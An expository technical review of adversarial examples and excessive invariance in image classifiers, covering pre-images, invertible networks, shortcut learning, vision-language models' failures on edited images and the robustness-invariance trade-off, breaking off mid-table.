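Several measurements suggest that training data vary in fewer directions than the input space has. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the straight directions along which a dataset varies most. Other methods estimate the intrinsic dimension from small neighbourhoods of data points, which allows for a curved surface. The PCA figures below come from Melamed and colleagues, and the local estimates come from Haldar and colleagues.

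| Dataset | Input coordinates | PCA directions holding 95% of the variance | Local PCA estimate | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 153 | 38 | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 216 | 9 | 31.7 |

All the estimates are far below the number of coordinates, but they differ on which dataset is more complex. They do not imply that the data do not vary in the remaining directions. In CIFAR-10, the other 2,856 PCA directions together account for 5% of the variance, and training has some effect on the weights along each of them.

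Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, compared photographs with the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with over 90% confidence. They sampled this set by starting from random static and following the gradient until the network's confidence passed that threshold. One of their measures, the participation ratio, is (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the principal directions. For a standard network on CIFAR-10, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for the sampled "cat" or "truck" images, but about 10 for real photographs of one class.

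The participation ratio gives little weight to directions in which the data vary only slightly. If the data have variance 1 in ten directions and variance 0.0001 in another 3,000, the ratio is about 10.6, although the data vary in 3,010 directions. The network's high ratio is also partly due to the sampling, since the search starts from uniform static, which already has a ratio of 3,072. Neither point changes the finding that small changes to static can produce confident answers.

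The comparison with human perception is weaker. Salvatore and colleagues use natural photographs to represent what people recognise, but people still recognise a cat in a photograph with a little static added, whatever the static's direction. The set of images that people would call cats therefore extends at least slightly in all 3,072 directions.

Some researchers argue that because a network's confident region for each class fills nearly all of image space, any image lies close to the region for a wrong class. In a toy model where each region is an ellipsoid, the expected squared distance between a random point and the region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the region's dimension rises. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, which is still much larger than an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, whose Euclidean length is at most 1.7. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional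 regions were more robust, which is better evidence for the argument, although this correlation does not show which property causes the other.

### Adversarial examples on and off the surface

Directions outside the data do not seem to explain all adversarial examples. If they did, discarding them would remove the examples, but Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, cite earlier tests in which reducing the dimension with PCA did not bring the expected robustness. On-manifold attacks also succeed, including those within the 32 data directions of MNIST.

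An attack along the surface is harder to interpret. The 2024 paper on the dimension gap defines on-manifold attacks as ones that people can see and that could mislead them too, so a network that changes its answer may be right. Attacks off the surface are less ambiguous. In the 1,000-coordinate example, no change to the 999 empty coordinates affects the label.

Directions in which the data vary only slightly lie between these cases. Haldar and colleagues illustrate them with birds and insects. Wing length varies widely and separates most examples, but a hummingbird's wings can be shorter than a large insect's, so a classifier must also use the presence of a beak. Gradient descent needs steps small enough for the high-variance feature, so it learns the low-variance one slowly. In their analysis of linear models, the number of steps needed to learn the low-variance feature grows with the square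 of the ratio between the two standard deviations, so a tenfold ratio means about a hundred times as many steps. Training accuracy can reach 100% long before the decision boundary is a safe distance from the data.

Very long training should then improve robustness, and the experiments appear to confirm this. After 4,000 passes through CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, a network kept about 60% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255, compared with the 47% quoted for an adversarially trained network. Networks with batch normalisation, which rescales activations using averages over each batch, did not become more robust. But all the attacks in these tests followed the gradient of the loss, which can be too close to zero to guide an attack after such long training. Until stronger attacks give similar results, the 60% may be due as much to attacks missing nearby adversarial examples as to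 decision boundaries being far from the data.

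## Why networks ignore changes that alter the correct answer

Most of the failures described so far are cases of excessive sensitivity. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the opposite fault, excessive invariance, partly to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. This loss penalises a network for giving the correct label a low probability. Once the network can classify the training examples using some of the evidence in each image, using the rest does little to reduce the loss.

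### Pre-images

A pre-image is the set of all inputs that produce the same result as a given input x. Jacobsen and colleagues define one for each stage of a classifier. The layer pre-image contains every input with the same activations as x at a chosen layer, the logit pre-image every input with the same logits, and the decision pre-image every input with the same answer. Equal activations imply equal logits, and equal logits imply an equal decision, so the layer pre-image lies inside the logit pre-image, which lies inside the decision pre-image. (The inclusion sign printed in the paper's Definition 1 is therefore wrong.)

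In the two-coordinate model with score t + 4n, the logit pre-image of (1, 0) is the line t + 4n = 1, and the decision pre-image of (1, 0) is the half-plane t + 4n > 0.

An invariance-based adversarial example is an input x* in one of these pre-images for which the oracle gives a different answer:

G(x*) = G(x) and o(x*) ≠ o(x),

where G stands for the activations, the logits or the decision. Matching the logits is much harder than matching the decision, because every class score has to stay the same. The network's confidence then stays the same too, so nobody could detect the change from the output.

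Ordinary networks discard information at many layers, which makes it impractical to compute their pre-images exactly. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore built a classifier that discards nothing until the end.

### A classifier that runs backwards

Their "fully invertible RevNet" consists of layers that can be undone. The simplest kind of invertible layer splits its input into two halves, a and b. It leaves a alone and replaces b with b + g(a), where g can be any small network. Computing g(a) again and subtracting it recovers b. The next layer swaps the roles of the two halves, so all the numbers eventually change.

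The final list, z, has as many entries as the input. The network uses the first few entries directly as logits, one per class. Jacobsen and colleagues call these entries z_s, the semantic variables, and the rest z_n, the nuisance variables. The network does not use z_n to classify the input. For a 784-pixel image of a digit, z_s has 10 entries and z_n has 774. Training applies the cross-entropy loss to z_s and does not constrain z_n.

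To find an input with the same logits as image A, the researchers run A and a second image B through the network, join A's z_s to B's z_n, and run the network backwards:

x* = F⁻¹(z_s from A, z_n from B).

The result has exactly A's logits, so it is a logit metamer of A. If z_s captured everything that makes a digit a 3, a metamer of a 3 would still be a 3, perhaps with B's slant or stroke width.

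In the two-coordinate task, for example, suppose the network sets z_s = n and z_n = t, and take the inputs A = (1, 1) and B = (−1, −1). Combining A's z_s with B's z_n gives an input with t = −1 and n = 1. The network still outputs plus, as it did for A, but the correct answer is now minus.

Metamers are not always realistic. If z_s and z_n depend on each other in real images, combining z_s from one image with z_n from another can produce a pair of values that no real image has.

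### Images with the wrong logits

Jacobsen and colleagues first tried the method on a task from *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), where the goal is to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. They used radii of 1 and 10 in 100 dimensions, instead of the original radii of 1 and 1.3, and their network classified the points perfectly. Yet in planes that contained a point and one of its metamers, they could move from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's answer.

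A classifier can have this flaw and still be perfectly accurate because the task has so much redundancy. For example, a classifier could compute the length of only the first 20 coordinates and output "outer" if that length exceeds 1. The length never exceeds 1 for a point on the inner sphere, and it falls below 1 for a random point on the outer sphere less than once in ten billion times. But if the other 80 coordinates of an inner point grow until the point reaches the outer sphere, the classifier will still output "inner". Adding ordinary training examples would hardly ever reveal the problem.

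On MNIST and ImageNet, the metamers looked like the image that supplied z_n, so one could combine the logits of almost any image with the visible content of almost any other. The invertible network's accuracy on ImageNet was comparable with that of ordinary networks (its top answer was wrong for 29.5% of photographs), so a weak classifier doesn't explain this result.

To check whether invertibility was the cause, the researchers also attacked a ResNet-152, an ordinary deep network. They used gradient descent to change the pixels of one image until its logits matched those of another, and again obtained images that looked like one class but had the logits of another.

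They also trained a new classifier on z_n alone, the part that the MNIST network did not use. Its error was 0.34%, against 0.39% for the logits. The difference is only five of the 10,000 test images, too few to conclude that z_n is the better source. But the variables that had no effect on the network's answer evidently contained almost everything needed to name the digit.

### The information that cross-entropy leaves unused

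An invertible network preserves all the information in its input, so z_s and z_n together contain as much information about the label as the image x does. The chain rule for mutual information divides this total in two ways:

I(y; x) = I(y; z_n | z_s) + I(y; z_s)

and, with the two parts in the opposite roles,

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s | z_n) + I(y; z_n).

Cross-entropy training raises I(y; z_s), the information about y in the logits. As I(y; z_s) approaches the total information about y, I(y; z_n | z_s) approaches zero, so z_n adds nothing about y beyond what is in the logits. However, z_n can still duplicate all of that information.

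For example, let the label be a fair coin toss and let t and n both equal it. If z_s = n and z_n = t, each holds the full one bit of information about the label. The loss can't fall any further, even though the network doesn't use t. If n then stops matching the label, the network's answers become guesses, although t still gives the right answer. The result on MNIST was close to this, with an error of 0.34%. Fano's inequality converts an error rate into a minimum amount of information, and here it implies that z_n held at least 3.28 of the 3.32 bits needed to identify one of ten equally common digits.

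*Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes how training can leave task-relevant information unused. Examples contribute less to the gradient once the network classifies them correctly using a feature it learned early. With the logistic loss, an example's contribution is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), where m is its score times its label. This factor is 0.5 when m = 0 but only 0.0067 when m = 5. The remaining gradient may then be too weak for the network to learn a feature that takes longer to learn.

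In the paper's two-dimensional demonstration, a network with 500 hidden units learned to separate two classes of points. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network used both coordinates. After a slight shift made them linearly separable, the same network used only the horizontal coordinate.

### A loss that penalises leftover information

Jacobsen and colleagues proposed a second loss, independence cross-entropy, which trains the network to remove label information from z_n. It adds a nuisance classifier that tries to predict the label from z_n:

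min over θ, max over φ of E[ −log p(y | z_s) + log q(y | z_n) ].

The invertible network's weights are θ, and the nuisance classifier's are φ. The probability p comes from the logits and q from the nuisance classifier. Training φ makes q as accurate as possible, while training θ makes p accurate and q inaccurate. Because the network is invertible, it can't destroy the label information it removes from z_n and has to encode it in z_s, alone or in combination with z_n. In practice, the researchers added a maximum-likelihood term to stabilize training.

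The q term is related to I(y; z_n) by the inequality

I(y; z_n) ≥ H(y) + E[log q(y | z_n)],

where H(y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the image. A better nuisance classifier gives a tighter bound. But pushing down a lower bound does not guarantee that the information itself reaches zero, since a stronger classifier might still find some.

This happened on MNIST, where a classifier on z_n had an error of 27.70% after training with the new loss, far above 0.34% but far below the 90% expected from guessing. By Fano's inequality, at least 1.6 bits of label information remained in z_n.

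The accompanying theorem concerns a shifted distribution, meaning new data in which some relationship from the training data no longer holds. It supposes that training has reduced I(y; z_n) to exactly zero, and it makes two assumptions about the new data:

- z_n does not become more informative about the label than it was in training.
- Knowing z_n does not make z_s more informative, so I(y; z_s | z_n) ≤ I(y; z_s).

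Under the shifted distribution, I(y; z_n) is then also zero, and the chain rule gives I(y; x) = I(y; z_s | z_n) ≤ I(y; z_s). The logits can't contain more information than the whole image, so the two sides must be equal, and the logits hold everything the shifted images reveal about the label. (The theorem as printed compares the logits with the information in the training images, but the proof establishes equality for the shifted ones.)

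Both assumptions exclude plausible cases. In the coin-toss data, the network could set z_s = t + n and z_n = t − n. During training t and n are always equal, so z_n is always zero and carries no information about the label, as the new loss requires. Now let n become a random sign while t still gives the label. Half the time t and n disagree, so z_s is zero and leaves the label unknown. The logits then carry half a bit of information about the label, although the input carries one bit. The theorem doesn't apply because z_n now also carries half a bit about the label, where in training it carried none.

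The assumption about z_s fails in the restaurant reviews where negated verbs are evenly mixed. If z_s represents the verb and z_n the adjective, neither predicts the sentiment alone, but the verb determines it once the adjective is known.

### What happened on shiftMNIST

Jacobsen and colleagues built shiftMNIST to test the new loss under this kind of shift. In one version, an extra pixel reveals the class in the training images but is missing from the test images. In the other, each class has its own background texture during training, but textures are random in the test images.

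| Network and training loss | Test error, pixel removed | Test error, random textures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.80% | 87.83% |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.09% | 73.71% |
| Invertible network, independence cross-entropy | 34.73% | 59.99% |

With random textures, the ResNet did little better than guessing, which would give an error of 90%. It had learned the backgrounds and made almost no use of the digits. Switching to an invertible network lowered the error by 14.1 percentage points, and the new loss lowered it by another 13.7, so the choice of network mattered about as much as the choice of loss. In the pixel version, the new loss made more difference, lowering the error by 22.4 points, compared with 16.7 for the change of network.

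The new loss clearly helped, but an error of 34.73% is still very high, given that the same kind of network has an error below 1% on this task under normal conditions. Some of the remaining error may come from label information left in z_n, and some from the shift itself, since removing a pixel that always accompanied a digit resembles the coin-toss case in which the theorem's assumption fails.

### Shortcuts and simple features

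Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many failures of deep networks are symptoms of one problem, shortcut learning. A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data and on test data of the same kind but fails when conditions change. Reading the class from the extra pixel in shiftMNIST is an example. The information argument explains why a network can learn such a rule and nothing more, but not which of several sufficient rules it will learn.

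One reason is simplicity bias, a tendency to learn the simplest rule that works. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates an extreme case with images made of two stacked halves. In one class, a handwritten 0 sits above a photograph of a car, and in the other, a 1 sits above a truck. Either half is enough to identify the class. The researchers trained four convolutional architectures on 50,000 of these images, then replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image.

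Replacing the digits reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Replacing the vehicle photographs had no effect on accuracy and left the distribution of logits essentially unchanged. The networks ignored the photographs when a digit was present, although they could have learned to classify them, since one of the networks, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

This test shows directly that a network can ignore a feature that predicts the label very well, and it requires no search for a special perturbation. The test images are not strictly invariance-based adversarial examples, because a 0 above a truck has no correct label.

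Running out of gradient can't be the whole reason networks ignore complex features. In another test by Shah and colleagues, the simple feature allowed only 95% accuracy, while each of the complex features allowed 100%. Fully connected networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data. They fitted at least 98% of their training examples, so they must have fitted many of the examples that the simple feature misclassified, but in a way that did not generalize. The same networks reached 100% when the simple feature was absent, so there was enough data to learn the complex ones.

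Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain this preference by the combined length of two descriptions, one of the rule and one of the labels it fails to predict. A complicated rule takes longer to describe, so it reduces the total only if it shortens the description of the labels by more than it adds, and that saving grows with the number of examples. In the stacked images, the digit already predicts every label, so adding the photograph to the rule would not shorten the total with any amount of data. When the simple feature is right only 95% of the time, the theory predicts a switch to the complex features once there are enough examples. Shah and colleagues did not see this switch with the amount of data they used.

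*Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) studied less extreme datasets, in which simple features predicted the label only for particular subgroups, and found that networks still made some use of the complex features.

Changing the training objective can also help. A generative classifier learns how likely an image is for each label, p(x | y), weights that likelihood by how common the label is, and picks the label with the highest result. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports that such classifiers performed better than ordinary ones under realistic distribution shifts. It proposes that this is because they have to model the whole input and can't rely only on the first sufficient feature. Like independence cross-entropy, this approach doesn't require anyone to know in advance which features are shortcuts.

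### Whether unlimited changes make the idea trivial

One could object that a network is bound to treat some inputs the same even though their correct answers differ, and that we learn nothing from finding them. Any network that maps 784 numbers to ten must give the same logits to many different inputs, and whenever it misclassifies an input, it gives that input the same label as inputs from another class.

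One reply is to count only small changes, as Tramèr and colleagues do and as *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) does. Another is that the metamers match every logit, not just the decision, and that the method works for arbitrary pairs of images, so it doesn't rely on the classifier's occasional mistakes.

Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, accept that the mere existence of sets of images that get nearly the same confidence from a network is not significant. They measured how far these sets extend in ordinary networks. They started from one image, such as a goose, and moved step by step towards another, such as a terrier. Before each step they removed the part of the movement that would change the network's confidence in "goose", and after each step they added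 a small correction to offset any loss of confidence.

They did this for about 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with five random targets for each. For a ResNet-50, the final images differed from their targets by a root-mean-square of 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about two brightness levels out of 255, but the network still assigned them to the source class. Its confidence in that class averaged 0.96 along the straight line from each source to its final image. By contrast, on a line from an ordinary adversarial image to a real image of the class it imitated, the median confidence in that class fell almost to zero partway.

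These results answer the objection that the finding is trivial, but they don't prove that the network ignores the difference between a goose and a terrier. The final image is also an ordinary adversarial example, a picture of a terrier that the network labels "goose" because of a change too small to see. The network may respond strongly to the visible difference between the two animals, and the small change may cancel that response.

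The cancellation is easy to see in a linear model with score t + bn. Let the source be at (1, 0) and the target at (−1, 0). The nearest point to the target that has the source's score is 2/√(1 + b²) away, which is 0.49 for b = 4 and 0.05 for b = 40. The score is also constant along the line from the source to that point. Making the model more sensitive to the nuisance therefore moves its blind spot closer to every target, even though its response to t is unchanged. The images made by optimising against the ResNet-152 are consistent with this explanation.

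Changes that nobody has optimised against a particular model avoid this ambiguity, because they are unlikely to contain a cancelling pattern. Examples include swapping the photographs in the stacked images and editing an ordinary photograph so that the correct answer to a question about it changes.

### Edited pictures and vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about images in text. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Vo, Dang and colleagues tested five of these models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, on altered images of familiar things, such as a puma with five legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes. They asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" All five models answered every question about the unaltered images correctly.

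| Subject | Typical change | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.12% |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.26% |
| Logos | Extra stripe, circle or similar element | 6.13% |
| Flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.25% |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.44% |
| Chess pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26.25% |
| Optical illusions, original and altered | Correct answer reversed | 50.87% |

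Average accuracy was 17.05% overall. It would be 11.4% without the illusions, which have yes-or-no questions that guessing gets right 50% of the time. About three quarters of the answers were the ones the researchers had predicted from common knowledge or from the surrounding pattern. For the five-legged puma, for example, the predicted answer was "4", which would have been correct before the change.

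The cause resembles a shortcut. Species almost always determines the number of legs, so a model can usually answer without counting. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds, accuracy rose to 38.14%. When they added the subject's name to the image, accuracy fell by 2 to 6 points. They also trained a linear classifier on the activations of the models' vision encoders, the parts that convert images into numbers for the language model, and it counted legs with 95.26% accuracy. As with z_n in the invertible network, the information was present but had little effect on the answer.

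Asking the models to check their answers barely helped, and GPT-5 and Grok-4 did similarly poorly. Models trained specifically to count scored higher, at 36.02%. People under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%, so some of the questions were hard for them too.

In other cases the encoder itself loses the difference. *un²CLIP* (2025) uses pairs of visibly different images that lie close together in the feature space of CLIP, a widely used vision encoder, but far apart in that of another encoder, DINOv2. The differences include orientation, number and viewpoint. Because CLIP's outputs for the two images are nearly the same, a language model that receives only these outputs has little to tell the images apart. Researchers chose the pairs for this similarity, so they can't be used to estimate how common such failures are.

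Later tests found the problem in newer models. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) removed essential parts of objects from images and asked whether the parts were visible. GPT-5.2 scored 93.2% on the original images, but models often described removed parts as clearly visible. Even with a simulated perfect detector, most models answered "not visible" less than 75% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 82.2%. Tools for cropping images and adjusting contrast made little difference.

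*Seeing without Looking* (2026) replaced the object that a question asked about with a different one, so the right answer was always "no". Six openly available models still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases. The paper also found that a model's answer can stay the same after its internal support for that answer has weakened considerably. In those cases the model has responded to the change, but not enough to alter its answer, so the new image is in the decision pre-image of the old one but not in its logit pre-image.

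Models' ability to detect changes varies widely, both between models and between kinds of change. *VDiff-Bench* (2026) showed 11 models pairs of images and asked what had changed, with "no difference" as one of the options. Accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 89.6%. Four models were much better at spotting changes in content than changes in appearance. They chose "no difference" for 48.1% to 80.9% of the questions about appearance, although every pair differed. Many of these changes in appearance would be nuisances if the task were to name the objects, but they are relevant when the task is to find differences.

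Some models did better on other tests of small edits. On *VB* (2026), a benchmark about what is visible in a photograph, GPT-4o scored 0.800 for handling minimal image edits and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.743, while the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.307. But in two model families that Vo and colleagues tested, the larger versions tended to do worse on the altered images and gave the familiar answer about 1.26 times as often as the smaller ones.

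## Whether robustness to nuisances costs sensitivity to the task

Adversarial training gives every point in a ball around a training example that example's label, so it can teach a network to ignore any task-relevant changes within the ball. Tramèr and colleagues argue that excessive sensitivity and excessive invariance are in a fundamental trade-off, and that defences against the first make the second worse. Their experiments with handwritten digits support this for the networks they tested. Their claim that the trade-off is fundamental is harder to defend, because the conflict comes from using a norm to decide which changes a network should ignore.

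### Why no radius rules out both faults

A distance measure is aligned with the oracle if, from any starting input, every input with the same correct answer is nearer than every input with a different one. If o(x₁) = o(x) and o(x₂) ≠ o(x), an aligned distance always gives

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂).

A single exception makes the distance misaligned, and exceptions are easy to find among pictures. For example, drawing a bar across a calculator-style 0 turns it into an 8. Suppose the 0 is 20 pixels tall and 12 wide, in pure white on black, with strokes two pixels thick. The bar turns 16 black pixels white, a step of Euclidean length 4. Moving the whole 0 one pixel to the right changes 72 pixels, a step of length 8.5, but it is still a 0.

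No radius for adversarial training covers the shifted 0 without also covering the 8. Below 4, the ball contains neither image, so the network may misclassify the shifted 0. Between 4 and 8.5, the ball contains only the 8, so training teaches the network to call the 8 a 0 and doesn't cover the shift. Above 8.5, the ball contains both images, so training covers the shift but still teaches the network to call the 8 a 0.

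The same thing happens with photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet picture with a pineapple, which changed the image by a Euclidean distance of 19. Random noise of the same size is imperceptible. A network whose output stayed the same under every change of that size would have to classify the pineapple as a goldfinch.

Finding a perfectly aligned distance measure is no easier than finding a perfect classifier. With such a distance and one labelled example of each class, anyone could classify a new input correctly by picking the class of the nearest example. Conversely, a perfect classifier provides an aligned distance, which is 0 between inputs with the same answer and 1 between all others. This equivalence applies only to perfect alignment over all inputs. A distance that is right about most small changes could still be useful in training, like the learned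 measure of visual difference that Addepalli and colleagues used.

The argument shows that training on a fixed ball can't guarantee that a network avoids both faults, but it doesn't show that every network must have one of them. A network trained with a small radius might still classify the shifted 0 correctly for some other reason, such as its convolutional design. A classifier that always agreed with the oracle would have neither fault, whatever the norm.

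The definition of alignment is also so strict that norms can fail to meet it even on easy tasks. Suppose the input is a number t and the correct answer is its sign. The point t = 10 has the same answer as t = 0.5 but is much farther from it than t = −0.1, which has a different answer, so the distance is misaligned. Yet the rule "answer with the sign of t" has neither fault and is easy to learn.

### Changing digits within the ball

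Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, to find out whether real networks have this problem. In 2020, it was the only image dataset on which networks could withstand large perturbations. For the test, they needed small changes that turn one digit into another.

Their automated attack compares a test image with training images of other digits. It rotates the training images by up to 20 degrees, shifts them by up to 6 pixels, and also shears and resizes them, then picks the version closest to the test image. For the ℓ0 norm, which counts how many pixels change, the attack then groups the pixels that differ between the two images into clusters and tries changing only some of the clusters. A generative model scores the results to find those that look most like the new digit. For the ℓ∞ norm, the attack moves every pixel towards its value in the other image, as far as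 the limit allows.

The attack doesn't use the network being tested, so the altered images can't contain a pattern tuned to cancel that network's response. Such patterns were the problem with the goose and terrier images.

The researchers made 100 such images for each setting. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the raters agreed on a new digit.

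| Change to the image | Share of images in which people saw a new digit |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| ℓ0, automated | 55% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.4, by hand | 88% |

Successful ℓ0 changes altered about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. (The paper's breakdown of the 100 ℓ0 images adds up to 107: 55 successes, 34 that kept their label, and 18 without a consensus.) The gap between 37% and 88% suggests that the automated attack fails on many digits that a person could change within the same limit.

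The next table compares six networks. The first column of figures shows how often each network still gives the original label under an ordinary attack, which is the accuracy that robustness benchmarks measure. The other columns show how often the network's answer matched the new label that people gave, counting only successful changes. ABS and Binary-ABS are two versions of a defence that compares an image with a generative model of each digit, and ℓ0-Sparse is a defence against changes to a few pixels.

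| Network | Original label kept, ℓ∞ attack of 0.3 | Agrees with people, ℓ0 | Agrees with people, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Agrees with people, ℓ∞ 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 0% | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| ℓ0-Sparse | 8% | 38% | 19% | 27% |
| ABS | 8% | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 1% | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 92% | 56% | 0% | 16% |

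On all three kinds of change, every defended network's answers matched people's less often than the undefended network's did. The two networks that did best against ordinary ℓ∞ attacks of 0.3 never changed their answer when an image was altered within that limit to show a different digit. Agreement with people is higher at 0.4 than at 0.3 because larger changes are more likely to alter a network's answer.

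These percentages come from few images. If the 0.3 column covers only the 21 successful automated changes, as its figures suggest, each image accounts for almost 5 percentage points. Agreement with people also doesn't follow robustness closely, since the ℓ2 network withstood hardly any ℓ∞ attacks of 0.3 and still agreed with people only 5% of the time. Even the undefended network missed two thirds of the changes at 0.3, so it was already excessively invariant.

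Tramèr and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, varying only the ℓ∞ limit used in adversarial training. As they raised it from 0 to 0.4, the networks agreed with people less and less. Even networks trained at limits below 0.1 did worse than the undefended one. A network trained at 0.2 kept only 6% accuracy under ordinary attacks of 0.3, so its robustness hardly extended beyond its training limit. Its invariance did extend beyond that limit, since it missed more of the changed digits at 0.3 and 0.4 than the undefended network did.

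The misalignment argument doesn't predict this. Under that argument, training is harmful when the ball contains images with a different correct answer, and there are probably few of those within 0.1 of an MNIST digit. Something about how networks learn must extend the invariance past the region where the network was trained to be invariant.

Certified networks have the same weakness. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within some limit can alter a network's answer. One network had a certificate for 87% of MNIST test images at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.4. On the 100 automated images at that limit, including those in which the digit hadn't changed, its answers matched 96% of the original labels but only 63% of people's labels (60% in the paper's introduction). On the 50 handmade images, its answers matched 12% of people's labels.

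People saw a new digit in 37% of the first set and 88% of the second, so a network that never changed its answer would score about the same. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network will keep the original label, which is no longer the right one. A limit of 0.4 is also extreme, because at 0.5 an attacker could turn every image the same uniform grey and no classifier could tell them apart.

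### Features that are too robust

The certified network ignores changes that turn a 3 into a 5, yet it still tells ordinary 3s and 5s apart. It must therefore be using overly robust features, which separate the test digits and are hard to alter but don't determine whether a digit is a 3 or a 5.

Adversarial training can favour a classifier that ignores the task-relevant coordinate. Suppose the task-relevant coordinate t is +0.5 or −0.5, the nuisance coordinate n is +1 or −1, and both always have the same sign as the label. The oracle determines the correct answer from t alone. If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.4, a classifier that uses only t still makes no errors. If the limit is 0.6, the attacker can reverse the sign of t in every example, so the same classifier gets everything wrong. A classifier that uses only n still makes no errors, so adversarial training will favour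 it. But a change of 0.6 in t can reverse the correct answer, and this classifier doesn't respond to it.

The full version explains how such a feature might arise. Outside the dataset, n matches the correct answer barely more often than chance, for example 50.5% of the time. The people who assemble the dataset discard unusual inputs, which might raise the agreement to 99% among those that remain. One candidate in MNIST is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5, which is presumably a poor predictor of whether a digit is an 8 in general but a fairly good one in that dataset. It is also robust at a limit of 0.4, since almost every pixel is so close to 0 or 1 that a change of that size can't move it across 0.5.

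A network can give a constant answer in every ball only if balls around images of different digits do not overlap. MNIST makes this possible because its digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so there are few in-between shapes. A dataset that included the altered digits, with the labels people gave them, would make such a network impossible to train.

The model also has many coordinates that are each only slightly aligned with the label. Tramèr and colleagues use them to argue that the most accurate classifier has the opposite fault and fails under tiny changes. Their proof doesn't hold as printed. In their model, the first coordinate always gives the oracle's answer and the only label errors are random, so a classifier that uses this coordinate alone is as accurate as any classifier can be. It also withstands every change smaller than 0.5. Their conclusion would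 require the first coordinate to be hard to learn, an alternative the paper mentions in a footnote. So one classifier avoids both faults at any limit below 0.5, even in the model built to explain the trade-off, and the conflict begins only when the limit allows changes large enough to alter the correct answer.

Randomising n during training would stop it from predicting the label, so using it would no longer help the network fit the labels. Tramèr and colleagues tried something similar on MNIST by letting the training attack rotate and shift each digit before perturbing its pixels. This rightly made high robustness at large limits harder to reach, because people would give many of those images a different label. The resulting networks agreed with people more often on the changed digits, but those trained at large limits still agreed less often than an undefended network. The method also only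 works for nuisances that someone can name in advance.

### How invariance spreads to other directions

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found a mechanism that could explain why invariance extends beyond the ball. They trained a fully connected network on 100-dimensional data in which either of two features was enough to classify every point. Along the first feature's direction, one class was at +a and the other at −a. Along the second's, the classes alternated every 10 units from −60 to 50. The other 98 directions contained noise.

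When a was below 0.2, the network used the alternating pattern and almost ignored the first direction. When a rose above 0.5, the network abruptly switched to a straight boundary along the first direction and ignored the second. All the networks classified the test data perfectly. Shifting the training points by a few tenths along the first direction had therefore made the network insensitive to the second, which is at right angles to it. The result was the same with other random seeds, and a little weight decay didn't make the network switch to the straight boundary earlier.

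One conjecture is that training tends to connect points of the same class by straight paths where it can. The straight boundary is simpler, but it can be at most a distance *a* from the points, whereas the alternating boundaries can be a distance of 5 away. Adversarial training can make the network switch back to the second direction if the attack can push points across the narrow gap in the first, because the first feature is then no longer useful.

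This would also explain why the CIFAR-10 networks' margins grew most at high frequencies even though the training perturbations were mostly low-frequency. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that small changes to the training images hide some predictive features from the network, which then stops responding to them altogether.

Very few images are enough to trigger the effect locally. Researchers took a ResNet-18 with 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, replaced 100 of its training images with adversarially perturbed versions, keeping the original labels, and trained it further. Accuracy was still 90%, but the boundary had moved much farther away from those 100 images in the direction of the original perturbation. It had moved far less near 1,000 unchanged images.

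They call this excessive invariance, but neither experiment has an oracle to determine whether the feature that the network drops is relevant to the task. Dropping a nuisance feature is an improvement, while dropping a relevant one removes sensitivity that the network needed. The mechanism shows how adversarial training could cause the losses seen on MNIST, but not how often adversarial training discards a relevant feature.

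Rajput's lower limit on a network's response to predictive nuisances concerns ordinary training, but he also compared ordinary and adversarial training on a small vision transformer. He measured the size of the Jacobian of the network's internal activations and a class-layout score, which is the average distance between the activations of images in the same class divided by the average distance between class centres. A lower score means tighter and better separated classes. The last column gives the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the sixth layer's activations.

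| Training on CIFAR-10 | Jacobian norm | Class-layout score | Accuracy from layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.58 | 1.093 | 68.2% |
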